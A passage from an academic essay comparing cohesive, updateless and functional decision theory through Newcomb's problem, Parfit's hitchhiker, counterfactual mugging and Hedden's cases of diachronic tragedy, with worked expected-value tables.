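The causal version passes the second test without any such assumption, but Greene doubts that it passes the first. Suppose the predictor makes the forecast at noon on July 1, 2017. Before then, a causal decision theorist would want to bind herself to taking one box, but afterwards she would want to bind herself to taking both. Her ur-prior doesn't include the date, so to choose a strategy from that standpoint, she has to ask how likely it is that noon on July 1, 2017 is still in the future.

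Let p be the probability that the prediction hasn't happened yet, and suppose the predictor is practically perfect. If the prediction has already happened, her strategy can't change m, the expected contents of the opaque box.

| Strategy | Value if she is before the prediction | Value if she is after it |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | m |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | m + $1,000 |

Taking one box is better by $999,000 in the first column and worse by $1,000 in the second. It has the higher score if p × 999,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 1,000, which simplifies to p > 0.001. The value of m makes no difference. For a predictor who is 99% accurate, the threshold rises slightly, to 1/980.

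Greene doubts that p has any definite value, so it is unclear whether p meets even the seemingly low threshold of one in a thousand. Without evidence, the agent has no calendar and no memories, and she doesn't know how long the world has existed or will last. Suppose there is a first day on which she could find herself but no last one. The days before the prediction are then a finite part of an infinite series. If she favors no day over any other, the total probability of those earlier days can't be any positive real number, so she should take both boxes. If she favors some days over others, p could be almost anything.

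Even if p has a definite value, the recommendation can depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose she could be in any of 100,000 days and considers them equally likely. If the predictor makes the forecast after the first 1,000 days, p is 0.01, which is above the threshold of 0.001, so she should take one box. If the forecast comes after only 50 days, p is 0.0005, which is below the same threshold, so she should take both. Making the prediction earlier lowers the probability that she is before the prediction, but the predictor is just as accurate and the people who take one box are just as rich.

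The size of the prizes matters too. Greene notes that even if p is 0.5, the causal version recommends both boxes once the smaller prize exceeds $500,000. With a smaller prize of $600,000, people who follow this advice usually get $600,000, while people who would take one box usually get a million.

The causal version has to determine whether the forecast is among the effects of the agent's strategy. A defender of Meacham could object that she never needs to ask what time it is, because the formula sums over possible worlds, which don't single out any moment as the present. But the list of worlds doesn't settle what her strategy causes. If we treat following a strategy as just performing certain acts, the forecast always comes too early to be an effect, and she should take both boxes. If we treat it as something like being bound, we have to decide when the binding starts.

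Isaacs and Levinstein in effect answer this by reading the theory as requiring people to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to at the beginning of their lives, before anyone made any predictions. On this reading p is 1, and the agent should take one box. But the same problem arises if the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born.

### Going back to the beginning

Greene argued in 2013 that an ur-prior takes away the agent's information when it should change her position in time. Under his alternative, inceptive maximization, she should follow the plan that would have maximized causal expected utility "at the beginning". She uses her present utilities and may use what she has since learned about her situation, including how reliable the predictor is. The rule passes the medical test because, if she had committed to not smoking before the lesion could form, the lesion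 would have been no less likely to form.

He uses a case with two predictions to show why the plan has to start so early. First, a psychologist awards the agent a billion dollars if she predicts that the agent will later accept $1,000. Later, a second psychologist awards the agent a million if he predicts that the agent will refuse it. Each psychologist is 90% reliable. Before both predictions, planning to accept is worth $900,101,000 and planning to refuse is worth $100,900,000. Between the predictions, refusing looks better, because the billion is no longer at stake. A rule that lets the agent use any earlier time therefore gives conflicting results, while a rule that starts before both predictions requires her to accept.

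Greene leaned toward taking "the beginning" to mean the beginning of everything rather than the start of a person's life, because otherwise it would matter whether a prediction was made moments before or after her birth. By 2018 he instead held that the experiment should start when someone can adopt a decision theory, which makes small differences in timing matter again. But if the experiment starts at the beginning of everything, it is unclear what a person's plan could have caused before she existed.

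In the 2018 paper, Greene suggests that functional decision theory might solve the problem, because it evaluates options by what depends logically on the output of the agent's decision procedure and so doesn't need a starting time. The paper doesn't mention inceptive maximization.

### What the forecast depends on

Recent work on causal models suggests another way to repair the causal version. Sjölander imagines a policymaker who can influence which decision theory people follow, for example through education, and asks which theory would make them better off on average. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on Δ, the amount by which the probability of a two-box forecast rises if people follow causal instead of evidential decision theory. People do better with causal decision theory if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, a ratio that is again 0.001 with the standard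 sums.

The two thresholds match because, with a practically perfect predictor, p is the probability that the agent's strategy can still determine the forecast, so switching strategies changes the probability of each forecast by p. Sjölander's version replaces a question about the date with a question about how the predictor works. A predictor who studies people's eye movements or neural activity may detect their decision theory itself, so Δ could be close to 1. If the predictor considers only age, sex and education, changing someone's decision theory won't change the forecast, so Δ is 0.

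The causal version of cohesive decision theory could adopt this approach by counting everything that causally depends on the agent's having a strategy as an effect of that strategy. She then wouldn't need to assign a probability to its being before noon on July 1, 2017. For worlds in which she faces a predictor who has examined her brain, she could estimate how much the examination revealed about her strategy. The theory would then clearly recommend taking one box in the usual story, but it would still recommend taking both if the predictor made the forecast before she was born.

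*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) casts doubt on applying Greene's first test to every version of Newcomb's problem. It describes realistic predictors who sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and forecast whatever people in that category usually do. These forecasts could be accurate enough for evidential and causal decision theory to disagree. Neal argues that people should take both boxes in such cases. If a person's strategy doesn't affect her category, the case resembles the Smoking Lesion, with the category in place of the lesion.

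Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a chooser can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person, and Neal argues that causal decision theory then recommends taking one box. Here she can sensibly ask whether she is choosing before or after the prediction, because a simulated chooser comes before it. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to be rich. Taking one box then has a 0.5 chance of causing the million to be there, far above the threshold of about 0.001.

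### The price of the evidential version

The evidential version avoids all these questions about timing. It recommends taking one box whether the prediction was made yesterday or before the agent was born, because the correlation between her strategy and the prediction is enough.

It also avoids some of the problems that arise in ordinary evidential decision theory from valuing good news. In a case by Isaacs and Levinstein, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too, and his captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

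If John never pays, seeing red makes him 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, the red light in front of him might be one that he rigged, so it is weaker evidence. Under ordinary evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay, although paying can't affect the coin. Under the evidential version of cohesive decision theory, he should not pay, because before he sees any light, his chance of torture is 0.5 on either strategy, and paying only costs him money.

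But the evidential version can still recommend a strategy merely because it is evidence of a good outcome, when people's backgrounds influence which strategies they follow. Suppose that one of Neal's predictors is 60% accurate, purely because people with different educations tend to reason differently about the boxes. From the initial standpoint, a strategy of taking one box is evidence that the agent belongs to a group for which the predictor fills that box. This strategy has an expected value of $600,000, against $401,000 for taking both. The evidential version therefore tells her to leave the $1,000, even though changing her strategy could not have changed her education or the forecast. Anyone who thinks Susan should smoke even if the lesion influences people's strategies has the same reason to reject this advice.

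## Cohesive and updateless decision theory compared case by case

Updateless decision theory, like cohesive decision theory, picks a whole plan without first updating on the agent's observations. But it treats her choice and a forecast as connected if the predictor made the forecast by running the same computation that she runs when she chooses. This connection is neither causal nor merely evidential.

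### A program that chooses its output

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks how a computer program, S, ought to choose. S has access to its own source code and receives a string of data, X, containing all its memories and everything its sensors have recorded. It must return another string as output.

Dai treats the physical universe as a larger program that runs S at one or more points. To assess an output, S works out how the larger program would continue if S returned that output whenever it received X. If S is unsure which larger program describes its universe, it considers several and gives each a probability. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

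The name "updateless" came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. The name fits because S never conditionalizes on X, which only determines which of its outputs S is choosing. S can still learn from experience, as Dai shows with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S gives a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gives to the color that is drawn. If the first ball is red, the best output for that history is 4/9, which conditionalization also gives. The two agree here, as they did for the bet on a die, because S's outputs don't affect the order of the balls.

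S may also have to consider other programs, such as one that has different code but always returns the same output as S. By choosing its own output, S also settles what that program returns, which Dai calls a logical consequence of the choice. Since no agent can work out all such consequences, Dai assumes that S has some "mathematical intuition" for estimating them, and leaves open how it would work.

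### Choosing every output at once

Dai revised updateless decision theory in February 2010 because of a case about copies. Someone trustworthy tells you that she has just copied you and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

Under the 2009 theory, copy 1 considers what copy 2 would do if copy 1 chose A. If it concludes that copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 chose B, so copy 1 expects to get nothing either way. If it concludes instead that copy 2 would choose B, then by symmetry copy 2 would choose A if copy 1 chose B. Both options then look worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

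| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Under the revised theory, each copy ignores its own number and compares all four rows. It picks one of the two rows that pay $10, then looks up the output for its number. Both copies run the same program, so they pick the same row and collect the money.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs as

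EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the programs that the agent cares about. M(f, E) is the probability of a history on the supposition that the agent implements f, and U(E) is the history's utility. Meacham's cohesive formula has the same structure, with a comprehensive strategy in place of f and possible worlds in place of histories. A comprehensive strategy is also a complete function that the agent assesses before taking her present situation into account. The revised theory is therefore closer to Meacham's than the original is, since in the original S assesses one output for the input it has received.

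Dai's mappings start from inputs, whereas Meacham's start from decision problems, which consist of credences, utilities and available acts. If two inputs would leave a person in the same decision problem, Meacham's strategies must assign the same act to both. Dai also writes a fixed utility function into S, so there is no need to choose between initial and current utilities.

Meacham's rule also handles ties less well than Dai's. It lets an agent perform any act that some best strategy assigns to her problem. The third and fourth rows tie for best, so copy 1 may choose A by following the third while copy 2 chooses A by following the fourth, and they win nothing. Eve can lose the Garden in a similar way, even though each piece she takes belongs to some good enough strategy. Dai's copies avoid this because their shared code breaks ties the same way for both.

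Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this method "policy selection". They argue that someone who selects policies can always imitate someone who conditionalizes, by selecting the policy that conditionalizing would produce, but someone who conditionalizes can't always imitate someone who selects policies. So selecting policies can't do worse than conditionalizing, as judged by the prior. But someone who thinks people should judge by what they now know won't see this as a reason to start selecting policies.

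### Processes that run the same computation

Soares and Fallenstein credit updateless decision theory with a second idea, logical dependence. Suppose people on opposite sides of the world enter 6288 + 1048 into two working calculators. Both calculators display 7336, although neither influences the other. It makes little sense to imagine one working properly and displaying a different number while the other still displays 7336. But if both calculators happen to be pink, we can easily imagine one being green without the other changing color.

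In functional decision theory, a decision is the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. The agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everything else that depends on the same function.

Suppose an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because she can't influence her twin and defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin also defects, so each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist reasons that her twin is computing the same function, so both will cooperate or both will defect. She therefore cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

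An evidential decision theorist also cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin does too. But in the Smoking Lesion she doesn't smoke, at least without the tickle defense, while a functional decision theorist does. The lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision, so the functional decision theorist treats its correlation with smoking like the matching colors of the calculators, as something her decision doesn't affect.

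In the twin case, the recommendation of causal cohesive decision theory depends on whether the twins were a single agent at the initial standpoint. If someone copied a single agent after that point, her strategy influences what both copies do, so they should cooperate. If the twins were always separate, neither twin's strategy influences the other's, so each should defect.

In a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein, evidential cohesive decision theory again avoids paying for good news. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict perfectly whether the investor would pay a demand for $100 million. The researcher sends the demand if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or if there is a scandal and the investor would refuse, and explains all this in the message.

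Once the demand arrives, refusing would show that there is a scandal and paying would show that there isn't, so an ordinary evidential decision theorist pays. A plan to refuse, however, costs an average of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million, which is the expected loss from the scandal itself, while a plan to pay costs an average of 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = $100.2 million. Neither plan is evidence about the scandal, so both versions of cohesive decision theory recommend refusing, as does functional decision theory.

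Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, mentions a similar blackmail case as one reason to read the colon in Meacham's formula causally. This case is a good reason to reject evidential decision theory for single acts, but not for whole plans.

Functional decision theorists can respond to observations without conditionalizing on them. One who sees the million in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes asks what her decision function should return for the input "full". If she imagines that it returns "take both", she also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and that she is probably looking at an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe her as choosing one output in this way, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which she chooses a whole policy. They add that the difference matters only in certain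 problems with several agents, which presumably include Dai's problem with copies.

The main gap in the theory concerns how she should imagine her function returning a different output. If it in fact returns "leave the $1,000", that is a mathematical truth, so she has to imagine a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition, and they agree that they have no general method. In the stories about predictors and twins, it is usually obvious which processes run the same computation, but the theory gives no general way to tell. Yudkowsky and Soares call the discovery of such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

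### Whether they are the same theory

Meacham's and Dai's formulas are very similar, but participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether the theories are the same. One called cohesive decision theory basically the original updateless theory. Another replied that, unlike the updateless theory, it doesn't describe agents and the world as computations, and that it is closer to updateless versions of evidential and causal decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein say only that Meacham's procedure is similar to Dai's.

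The reply seems right. Meacham gives the colon in ic(w : CS) a causal reading and an evidential one, but doesn't mention a logical one. The first comment also uses the less similar version of updateless decision theory, the original, which assesses one output at a time. But Meacham's formula is compatible with a logical reading. If we let ic(w : CS) be the probability of a world on the supposition that the agent's decision function implements the strategy, the result is very close to Dai's revised theory and would also face Schwarz's objection.

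### Verdicts in five cases

In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that appears in the literature, and "derived" marks one that follows from the theory's formula. In the causal column, the initial standpoint comes before the prediction if possible, but no earlier than the agent's birth. The last column covers updateless theories that use logical dependence, including functional decision theory.

| Case | Causal cohesive | Evidential cohesive | Updateless |
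|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | One box (derived) | One box (derived) | One box (stated) |
| The same, with the prediction before birth | Both boxes (derived) | One box (derived) | One box (derived) |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Leave the $1,000 (derived) | Leave the $1,000 (stated) | Leave the $1,000 (stated) |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, already in the city | Pay (derived) | Pay (derived) | Pay (stated) |
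| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Pay (derived) | Pay (derived) | Pay (stated) |

Meacham states the verdict in the evidential column. In the last column, Yudkowsky and Soares state three verdicts for functional decision theory, and Dai states the verdict on the mugging.

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, all three theories recommend taking one box, but for different reasons. On the causal version, the agent's strategy influences the forecast, while on the evidential version, her strategy is evidence of the forecast. On the updateless theory, the predictor's accurate model of her decision function works like a second calculator.

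If the predictor is one of Neal's, who relies only on how people with the agent's education usually choose, it never runs the agent's computation. The updateless theory therefore agrees with the causal version and recommends taking both boxes.

### A prediction made too early to influence

Meacham's causal decision theorist takes both boxes when the prediction is made before she is born, even if she can bind herself, so causal cohesive decision theory also recommends taking both.

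Soares and Fallenstein use a similar case to argue that policy selection isn't enough without logical dependence. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will do so only if confident that the agent would pay. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that selects policies by their causal effects will still pay, because the researcher's forecast is based on the original code, which nothing the agent does from its inception onward can influence. An agent that accounts for logical dependence reasons that the original code will produce the same decision it makes. It therefore refuses to pay, and the researcher foresees this and doesn't release the virus.

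Barnett replies that causal influence is enough if we correctly identify where a policy begins. On Barnett's view, an agent's policy begins with the earliest physical thing that implements its way of deciding, which for an artificial agent is the original source code. The code influences both the researcher's forecast and the agent's later behavior, so an agent that chooses among policies by their causal effects should refuse as well.

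On this view, a robot should take one box even if the predictor read its code before anyone switched it on. But Barnett takes a human policy to begin with a collection of neurons, so a human should still take both boxes if the predictor made its prediction before those neurons existed.

Barnett also describes a case that separates causal from logical dependence. Two graduate students each build an agent, and the agents will play the twin game. In one version, both students copy an algorithm a professor wrote on a whiteboard. In another, the professor only tells them to use their favorite decision theory, and they independently write the same algorithm. The whiteboard is a common cause of what the agents do, so Barnett's theory treats them as having a single policy in the first version. In the second, each agent has its own policy and can't influence the other. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the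 agents run the same function in both versions, so they should cooperate in both.

It seems odd that an agent should have to know whether its designers had looked at the same whiteboard. But logical dependence has a drawback too, because it requires the predictor to do something that counts as running the agent's computation. Someone who predicts a child's choice before her birth may just have noticed that people in her family usually take one box. In that case, the updateless theory recommends taking both boxes, as the causal version does. The one-box recommendation in the table holds only if the predictor modeled how she would reason, which is hard to imagine decades before she heard of the problem.

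### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit invented a case in which a person is dying in the desert and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. These figures are from Yudkowsky and Soares, who treat being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000. She agrees to pay, and the driver believes her and takes her to the city. Should she pay?

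Causal and evidential decision theorists say she shouldn't pay, since she is already safe and paying would just cost her $1,000. But if she knows she will reason this way, she can't sincerely promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

As in the transparent-box case, we can compare the plans from before the driver's judgment:

| Plan | Chance of a lift | Expected value |
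|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | 0.99 | 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990 |
| Don't pay | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000 |

Paying is better by $979,010, so both versions of cohesive decision theory recommend it. Timing is not a problem for the causal version here, because the driver decides while the hitchhiker is talking to her.

In the transparent-box case with a 99% accurate predictor, the plan to leave the $1,000 also beats the plan to take both boxes by $979,010, provided the agent takes both if the million is missing. The figures match because the payoffs in the two cases differ only by a constant. If we add $1,001,000 to every outcome in the desert case, paying in the city is worth $1,000,000, keeping the money $1,001,000, and being left behind $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call the two choices equivalent, and ask why some philosophers would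 pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that the descriptions mislead us, since one emphasizes money in plain view and the other a death in the desert.

They also mention that the hitchhiker would be betraying someone who saved her life. This makes the case weaker evidence for their theory than the matching payoffs suggest. Many people think they should keep a promise to a rescuer even if it leaves them worse off, which would explain the intuition that she should pay without appealing to plans. The hitchhiker also has a chance to resolve to pay, so McClennen's theory can recommend paying too. But it can't recommend that someone leave the $1,000 if she first hears about the predictor when she sees the boxes. A better test would be a case without a promise, a rescuer or advance warning.

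### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described such a test in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 after tails. Nothing else depends on whether you pay.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay when Omega asks, although both would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. They would therefore bind themselves to pay if they could, like the other agents Arntzenius and colleagues describe.

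Suppose Omega predicts perfectly. Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the plan to refuse is worth $0. Both versions of cohesive decision theory therefore recommend paying, even though you know the coin landed tails, but the causal version does so only if your initial standpoint also comes before Omega's prediction.

The coin needn't be fair. If the initial probability of heads is h, paying is the better plan when h × 10,000 is greater than (1 − h) × 100, which means h is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. As with the robot that started up knowing about the million, someone whose first credences already included the result of the toss should refuse to pay, unless she uses an ur-prior, which leaves the result out.

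Dai writes the mugging as a short program, with heads and tails swapped. The agent starts with $100 and wants to maximize its expected final balance. If it would pay, its balance is $0 after one result and $10,100 after the other, for an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it keeps $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950.

Dai assumes only that paying makes a favorable prediction more likely by a large enough margin, so Omega can be imperfect. With these sums and a fair coin, the margin is one percentage point. If Omega is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, accuracy above 50.5% is enough.

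Barnett discusses a version of the mugging with larger stakes, where planning to pay $5 if the coin lands one way gives the agent a chance of receiving $1,000,000 if it lands the other way. Barnett's theory doesn't settle the case until one decides whether to treat the coin as having already landed or as still random. If the coin is treated as random, the plan to pay has an expected value of $499,997.50. Barnett accepts treating it as random but admits to having no compelling argument for doing so in the mugging itself, and relies instead on Parfit's hitchhiker.

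The hitchhiker provides less support than Barnett needs. She is alive because she was willing to pay, just as the woman looking at the million has it because she was willing to leave the $1,000. Omega's victims have gained nothing from their willingness to pay, because Omega asks for the $100 only when the coin has landed the wrong way. They are more like the nation whose threat has failed. On Gauthier's later view, they should refuse, because paying leaves them worse off than if they had never had such a plan.

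A symmetrical version avoids this difference. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. But when Omega asks, refusing still saves you $100, because the reward depends on what you would have done after the other result. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore refuse and are sure to end up worse off than those who pay, much as Gretel was sure to lose by taking both bets. This is stronger evidence against their theories than Nesov's version, where someone who refuses after tails ends up $100 ahead.

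Someone could refuse to pay in Nesov's version because they care more about how things go in the actual world than about how they would have gone. This attitude is natural, but neither formula can represent it. Dai assigns utilities to histories of programs and Meacham assigns them to worlds, and neither lets the utility depend on which one the agent turns out to be in. If people's values do depend on this, the $4,950 measures something they no longer care about once they have seen how the coin landed.

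Anyone who would pay Omega also has to worry about fraud. A swindler could keep tossing a coin until it landed tails, then tell the same story and ask for $100. Barnett rightly says that this is a different problem and that someone who knows about the trick shouldn't pay. But suppose an agent can't tell swindlers from honest predictors. If she would pay, each meeting with an honest predictor is worth $4,950 to her on average, and each meeting with a swindler costs her $100. She should therefore plan to pay if more than about 2% of those who might approach her are honest.

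### Replacing the coin with arithmetic

In the cases so far, the causal version of cohesive decision theory has differed from the updateless theory mainly over early predictions, and the evidential version over correlations that involve no shared computation. Both versions can also differ from the updateless theory in the mugging if Omega uses a fact of arithmetic instead of a coin. Suppose Omega will pay you $10,000 if the millionth decimal digit of π is even and you would have paid $100 had it been odd. At first you have no idea what the digit is. Omega then shows you a calculation proving that it is odd and asks for the $100. The verdicts below are all derived from the theories' formulas.

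Meacham's sum runs over possible worlds, and on the usual view mathematical truths hold in all of them. If the digit is odd, there is no possible world where it is even, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads. A logically omniscient ur-prior, which assigns probability 1 to every logical and mathematical truth, therefore gives the even digit a probability of 0. The plan to pay is worth −$100 and the plan to refuse is worth $0, so both versions recommend refusing.

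Meacham's second formula, in which the agent averages over candidates for her initial credences, doesn't change this. Before she saw the calculation, she could have been unsure whether the right candidate assigned probability 1 to the digit being even or to its being odd. But the formula weights the candidates by her current credences, and she now knows which one was right. She would pay only if she gave enough weight to candidates that assigned intermediate probabilities to the digit being even.

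Suppose instead that her prior gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The plan to pay is then worth $4,950, as with the coin, and the threshold is again about 1%. An updateless agent with such a prior pays, even though it has seen the proof. Whether Dai's agent has such a prior depends on its mathematical intuition. It pays if it compares mappings before it calculates the digit, and refuses otherwise.

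So updateless decision theorists have their own version of the problem of choosing a standpoint, because they have to decide how much mathematics an agent may do before it settles on a policy. It must do some, since an agent that knew no arithmetic couldn't work out that 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 is positive. But if it does enough to learn the digit, it loses the chance to commit to paying before it knows the digit. There seems to be no natural stopping point between these extremes.

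Functional decision theorists can't avoid the question by making the prior logically omniscient. Such a prior would already be certain of what the agent's decision function returns. Every other output would have a probability of 0, so the agent couldn't compare the outputs by ordinary conditional probabilities. Functional decision theorists need a way to suppose that the function returns something else, and Schwarz points out that they lack one. Meacham has less need for one on the causal and evidential readings, because he treats which strategy a person follows as a contingent fact about her.

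A defender of cohesive decision theory could give the agent an initial standpoint that is uncertain about arithmetic, and she would then pay in the case with the digit of π as well as in the case with the coin. But Meacham describes the ur-prior as what she ought to believe if she had no evidence, and she doesn't seem to need evidence to know the digits of π, since she could calculate them without observing anything.

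## Whether a person at one time answers to plans made at another

Someone who pays Omega after tails is acting on a plan that was best before the toss. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that she is bound by such a plan, even if she made it herself. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), he starts from what he calls diachronic tragedy, in which a person foreseeably carries out one sequence of acts because she favors each act when its time comes, although at every point she would have preferred another available sequence. He later published the chapter on this as an article, *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013).

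### Kinds of diachronic tragedy

The simplest cases involve changing preferences. Hedden adapts one from Parfit, in which a 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist but knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out. Suppose that at either age, a gift to his own side is worth 10 to him, a gift to the other side is worth −10, and each gift costs him 2 in lost money.

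| | Worth to him at 20 | Worth to him at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to the left only | 8 | −12 |
| Gift to the right only | −12 | 8 |
| Both gifts | −4 | −4 |
| Neither gift | 0 | 0 |

At 20, signing makes things better by 8 whatever he does later, so he signs. At 60, giving to the right makes things better by 8 whether or not he signed, so he gives. He ends up with −4, although at both ages he would have preferred to make neither gift.

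The nobleman's case and the game between an agent and her psychological twin are both Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the nobleman's case, the players are the nobleman at 20 and the nobleman at 60. Philosophers call these his time-slices, meaning the person as he is at each time.

A person's preferences can also shift just because time passes. A time-biased person would rather have her pains behind her, even if that means more pain in total. Tom Dougherty showed in 2011 that this bias can leave her worse off if she is also risk averse, meaning she will accept a slightly worse average outcome to narrow the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

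In Hedden's version of Dougherty's case, a coin toss has settled which of two courses of surgery a patient will have, but she doesn't know the result. The early course means four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course means three on Thursday. Because of amnesia, she won't know on Wednesday whether she had surgery the day before. A pill taken on Monday would shorten Thursday's surgery by 29 minutes on the early course and lengthen it by 31 on the late course. A pill taken on Wednesday would lengthen it by 30 minutes on the early course and shorten it by 30 on the late course.

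| Pain still to come | Early course | Late course | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, without the pill | 5 h | 3 h | 4 h |
| Monday, with the pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 4 h 1 min |
| Wednesday, without the second pill | 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 2 h 1 min |
| Wednesday, with the second pill | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 2 h 1 min |

Monday's pill narrows the gap in total pain between the two courses from two hours to one and adds only a minute to the average. Wednesday's pill narrows the gap in the pain still to come from three hours to two and adds nothing to the average. She takes both, and on either course she suffers a minute longer than if she had refused both. On Wednesday, a patient without the bias would still care about the four hours of pain she may already have had. She would refuse the second pill because it would widen the gap in her total pain from one hour to two.

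Hedden's case of intransitive preferences is a money pump. Foresight saved the tea drinker from the earlier pump because refusing an offer ended the trading. Hedden uses an arrangement of Dougherty's in which refusing one offer doesn't stop the others. Someone prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. She has one of each and will get three offers, each for an extra ten cents: a blueberry pie for her cherry pie, an apple pie for a blueberry pie, and a cherry pie for an apple pie. Since all three offers will come regardless, she favors each swap whatever she expects to do about the rest. She ends up with the same three pies and 30 cents less. Foresight helps her no more than it helps Eve, which weakens the earlier contrast between them.

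Hedden uses Eve's case as his example of a tragedy with infinitely many decisions. His example of imprecise preferences is a choice between a safari and a scuba diving holiday, where the person's preferences permit the loss but don't force it.

The remaining cases come from arguments about how to revise credences and rank gambles. Suppose someone gives a fair die the usual probabilities but will raise her credence in a six to 1/2, not 1/3, if she learns that the number is even. A bookie can exploit this with a strategy of the kind David Lewis described. Before the roll, she sells the bookie a ticket for 34 cents that pays $1 on a six, with a refund if the number is odd. She also accepts a side bet that wins her 6 cents if the number is even and costs her 5 cents if it is odd. If she learns that the number is even, the bookie sells her a ticket with the same $1 payout on a six for 49 cents.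 She finds every deal favorable when she makes it. But she loses 49 − 34 − 6 = 9 cents if the number is even, because the payouts on the two tickets cancel out, and 5 cents if it is odd.

Bas van Fraassen argued for the Reflection Principle in a similar way, as did Howard Raiffa for the Sure-Thing Principle. The Sure-Thing Principle requires a person to prefer A to B exactly when she prefers a lottery with A as a prize to an otherwise identical lottery with B in its place.

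### The No Way Out argument

Many philosophers infer from such losses that the attitudes behind them are irrational. Hedden is suspicious of the inference, partly because philosophers use it against intransitive preferences but rarely against Eve's. An attitude can also be harmful without being irrational. People with an inflated sense of their own talents tend to be happier and more successful, but that doesn't make an accurate sense of them irrational.

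He therefore constructs the best argument he can find for the inference and calls it the No Way Out argument:

1. A set of preferences is irrational if, in some cases, a person with those preferences will do something she rationally ought not to do, no matter what she does.
2. Preferences that lead to diachronic tragedy put people in such cases.
3. So preferences that lead to diachronic tragedy are irrational.

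The first premise is based on the idea that rational people don't do what they rationally ought not to do. So if certain preferences make such acts unavoidable, nobody who has them can be rational.

The nobleman illustrates the second premise. At 20 he ought to sign, and at 60 he ought to give to the right, because in each case he prefers to. But at each age he prefers doing neither to doing both, so he also ought not to do both, and he can't satisfy all three requirements.

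The third of these requirements applies to a sequence of acts. Arntzenius and colleagues had already denied that such requirements exist, arguing that they couldn't motivate anyone. Hedden rejects the second premise with a different argument, about what a person's options are.

### Decisions as options

Hedden uses "option" to mean something that a person can be rationally required to do or not to do. He thinks she must be able to do it and believe that she can, and that anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Otherwise, he argues, claims about what she ought to do couldn't guide her, support criticism of her, or help predict what she will do if she is rational.

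Suppose Jane can wade across a raging creek but seriously doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Suppose also that she has a double with the same beliefs and desires who can't wade across. It would be just as strange to expect one of them to wade in and the other to go straight home.

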